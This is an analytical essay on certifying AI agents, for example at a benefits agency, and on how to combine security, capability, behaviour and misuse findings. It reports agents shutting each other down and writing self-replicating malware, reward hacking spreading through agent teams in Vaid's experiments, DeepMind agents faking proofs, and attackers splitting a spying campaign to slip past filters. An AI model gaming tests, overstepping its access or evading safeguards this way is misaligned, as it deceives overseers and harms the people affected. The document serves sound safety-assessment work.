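Companies have long had to guard against employees who misuse legitimate access. An AI agent with its own account creates a similar risk. Prompt injection gives an outsider control of that account, but an agent may also misuse the account without an attacker, for example to finish a task.

Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an experiment in which Anthropic had several Claude agents work on the same codebase with slightly different goals, such as converting it to different programming languages. The agents tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to self-replicating malware. They all had permission to work on the code, so testing whether outsiders could get in would not have revealed the problem. A company's own systems are also at risk. METR (2026) mentions that OpenAI's own infrastructure was compromised after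 the attack on Hugging Face, though METR did not investigate that compromise.

The harm from such an insider depends on both its conduct and its access. Suppose the benefits agent handles 500 files a day and, in one file out of 2,000, looks for a missing figure in somebody else's file. It will try this about once every four days. Every attempt fails if its account can open only the current claimant's file, but if the account can open every file, every attempt succeeds and the log records what looks like normal work. In both cases, the behavioral finding is 1 in 2,000, and the host security testers may report that they found no way for an intruder to get in.

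Testers have to examine the agent's conduct and its access together to learn how much harm it could do. They could tell a copy of the agent to open as many unrelated files as possible, and then check which ones it reached. The result is useful even if the agent would rarely do this without being told to.

David C recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. This reduces the danger from both hidden instructions and misbehaving agents. At the benefits agency, one copy of the model could read the claimant's letter without access to any case file and pass on only a date and an amount, neither of which could carry a hidden instruction. A second copy could use those two values with the case file, without seeing the letter. But the agency would lose details, such as a claimant's explanation of why their income fell.

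### Cheating that spreads

Most offices that use agents will run many copies, and an agent that behaves well alone may misbehave in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

The agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions were not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer the faulty test required. In the team experiments, each agent could also open a shared record of its teammates' programs, usually with labels showing which the system had accepted.

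Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, the rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat and 4% among those that saw only honest work. These figures come from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Vaid then varied the number of accepted cheats in the record for three models.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
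| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |

The 44% in the first row is surprisingly high, given how rarely the same model cheated alone. The likely cause is one sentence in the team instructions telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading that sentence, while 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it. A vendor could cause a similar change by editing the instructions, without modifying the model.

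Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Models therefore differ greatly in how susceptible they are to a group, and a certifier can measure this. But the ranking may not hold elsewhere. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Cheating spread even after an AI reviewer caught it. The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the system accepted a cheat than afterwards. Given the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label and 82% when it was labeled "accepted".

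Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbors. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But on the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so a single cheater doesn't always cause cheating to spread.

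Agents may copy an accepted cheat because it looks like permission or because it supplies a method they hadn't found. If the method matters most, some lone agents were honest partly because they didn't know how to cheat, which is a limit on their capability. Vaid favors the first explanation, because agents copied the same code much more often when the record labeled it as accepted. But most agents also copied cheats labeled as rejected, so the method probably matters too.

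Every task involved programming, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. A study at Google DeepMind suggests that agents can also start the cheating themselves. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found that it could redefine a theorem's symbols to make the theorem trivially true. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

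The benefits agency could create similar conditions by giving its agents a folder of signed drafts as examples. If a caseworker signed a draft containing an invented payslip, the other agents would see it as approved work. The vendor ran its 5,000 trials with each agent working alone, so they wouldn't show how agents respond to such a draft. Nobody knows whether Vaid's results carry over to benefit decisions, but testers could plant one such draft in the folder and repeat the trials.

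Groups of agents can also defeat misuse safeguards. Anderson describes a hacking group that split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. A filter that checked each task separately could find little to block. But developers seldom test groups of agents. Apart from some basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5, the only multi-agent test Anderson found in system cards was a contest between AI-run businesses.

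### What each answer assumes

These failures are hard to assign to a single question because a finding on one question usually depends on assumptions about the other three. The table lists the main ones.

| Finding | Assumed about host security | Assumed about capability | Assumed about behavior | Assumed about misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Host security:** intruders can't reach the data | – | The model lacks the skill to break its restrictions | The model won't misuse its own account | Nobody can use the model to attack the host from inside |
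| **Capability:** the model can, or can't, do a task | The weights in use are the ones that testers examined | – | The model tried its best in the test | Nobody plants false information or instructions in its material |
| **Behavior:** the model rarely acts badly | Nobody has altered the model, its instructions or the logs | The model can't recognize and game the test | – | Nobody is steering the model with hidden instructions |
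| **Misuse:** people can do little harm with the model | The weights stay private, and the safeguards stay on | Testers found out how much the model can do | The model doesn't help users get around its safeguards | – |

Every finding depends on the others, so a certifier can't settle one question completely before starting on the next. Host security and behavior, for example, depend on each other. An intruder who altered both the agent and its logs could make the agent's record look clean, and the certifier might then cite that record as evidence that the agent could be trusted with its account.

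One solution is to replace an assumption with a restriction that ordinary software enforces. An agency that blocks the agent from opening unrelated files no longer has to assume that the agent won't try to open them. It still has to assume that the agent can't break the restriction, which is safer to assume of a weak model than of one with Mythos Preview's hacking skill.

### The case for judging the whole

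Brundage and colleagues make the best argument for a combined assessment. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor correctly judges one part of a system or company but wrongly treats that judgment as sufficient for the whole. An auditor can easily make this mistake because the part that is easiest to examine may not be the most dangerous. They draw a similar lesson from aviation, where analyzing whole systems gives better evidence for safety decisions than analyzing components.

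In the failures above, an auditor could be right that Copilot followed its permissions, that R1-0528 was running on a secure server, or that a single agent rarely cheated. The auditor would be wrong to conclude from that that the office using the system was safe.

This is a good argument for examining the whole system, but not for giving it a single grade, since a team that tests the whole system can report several results. If four teams test the benefits agent separately and all give it top marks, combining the marks won't reveal that a letter can hijack it.

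### What one grade hides

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose an exact rule for combining results. Assessors interview the people involved with a system, examine its data, code and documents, and rate both the process and the outcomes on many subjects. Each rating is Lagging, Basic, Intermediate or Industry-Leading. The assessors then give each stage of the system's life a rating from 1 to 4:

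- **1:** the assessors lacked the access to rate at least one subject.
- **2:** they had access, but at least one subject was Lagging.
- **3:** the lowest subject was Basic.
- **4:** every subject was at least Intermediate.

The lowest stage generally determines the overall rating. The table applies the rule to four imaginary systems.

| System | Purpose | Data | Modeling | Testing | Deployment | Overall |
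|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent, but assessors couldn't see its training data | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | **1** |
| Excellent, but with no plan for shutting it down | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | **2** |
| Lagging at every stage | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | **2** |
| Basic at every stage | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | **3** |

Using the lowest rating is better than taking an average. The system with no shutdown plan would average 3.6, but good paperwork elsewhere doesn't help an agency that can't stop a harmful agent. However, the rule gives that system a 2, the same grade as one that lags at all five stages. The grade doesn't show that the first vendor needs to fix only one stage to raise it, while the second must fix all five.

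The lowest grade, a 1, means that the assessors couldn't complete their work, but it's also easy to misread as the worst performance. The benefits vendor might get a 1 only because it built its agent on another company's model and can't show anyone the training data. One expert Kim and colleagues interviewed thought the framework was less applicable to general-purpose AI, and three suggested changing it for systems that use another company's model, for example by skipping some stages.

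Their report template lists the rating for every stage, so a buyer who reads the full report can find the weak one, but a vendor may advertise only the overall grade. Even the stage ratings don't match the four questions, since limits on inappropriate use, monitoring and shutdown plans all belong to the deployment stage. The rule has also had little testing. Kim and colleagues tried the framework on a document-tagging tool and a system for allocating housing assistance, but they did not collect the data used or the performance recorded in either case.

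A single grade also requires the certifier to decide how much each failure matters, which depends on how the model is used. Hidden instructions may pose little risk to a hospital that uses a model only on its own typed records, but much more to a benefits agency that uses one to read letters from strangers. The same grade can't reflect both situations well.

### Separate findings in one report

A compromise is to test the whole system but report each finding separately, with its dependencies and the conditions under which it expires. Brundage and colleagues already want findings to expire when their assumptions no longer hold. A report could also link the findings, so that a change to the system invalidates only those that depend on the changed part. The report for the benefits agent might contain the following entries, with an invented result in the last row.

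| Finding | Depends on | Lapses when |
|---|---|---|
| Testers found no way into the case files through the servers or accounts | The agent's account opens only the current file | The agency widens the account's access or adds a tool |
| The agent drafted 970 of 1,000 past decisions correctly | The present model and income rules, and complete files | The model or the rules change |
| The agent invented a missing payslip in 10 of 5,000 trials | No hidden instructions, and each copy working alone | The model or its instructions change, or copies begin to share drafts |
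| Ten caseworkers failed to obtain a dossier | The present filters and limits on access | Anyone changes the model, the filters or the limits |
| Hidden instructions altered the draft in 3 of 400 test letters | The complete system as installed | Any part of it changes |

If the government raised the income limit, the agency would need new evidence about accuracy and hidden instructions, but its evidence about the servers would still be valid. If the certificate gave only one overall grade, the certifier would have to withdraw the whole certificate or leave it in force based on an outdated accuracy test.

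Without the last row, the report would contain the abstraction error that Brundage and colleagues warn about, because every other finding describes the system when nobody is trying to hijack the agent. An agency that ran many copies of the agent would also need a group test.

This kind of report has drawbacks. Four of the five findings would lapse with each new model, so a vendor that updates often would have to automate most of the tests. Someone also has to tell the certifier about each change. FedRAMP lets providers make many model changes before announcing them, so the agency's contract would have to require earlier notice. The list of dependencies will also be incomplete, because testers can include only the ones they think of. Few would have listed "the agents have no way to leave messages for one another" before the attack on Hugging Face.

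Busy buyers will still want a short summary. The certifier could state the weakest finding in words, such as "Hidden instructions altered 3 of 400 drafts." An agency that reads letters from strangers would then know what to fix before it bought the agent, and a hospital that uses only its own records could decide that the problem hardly affects it.
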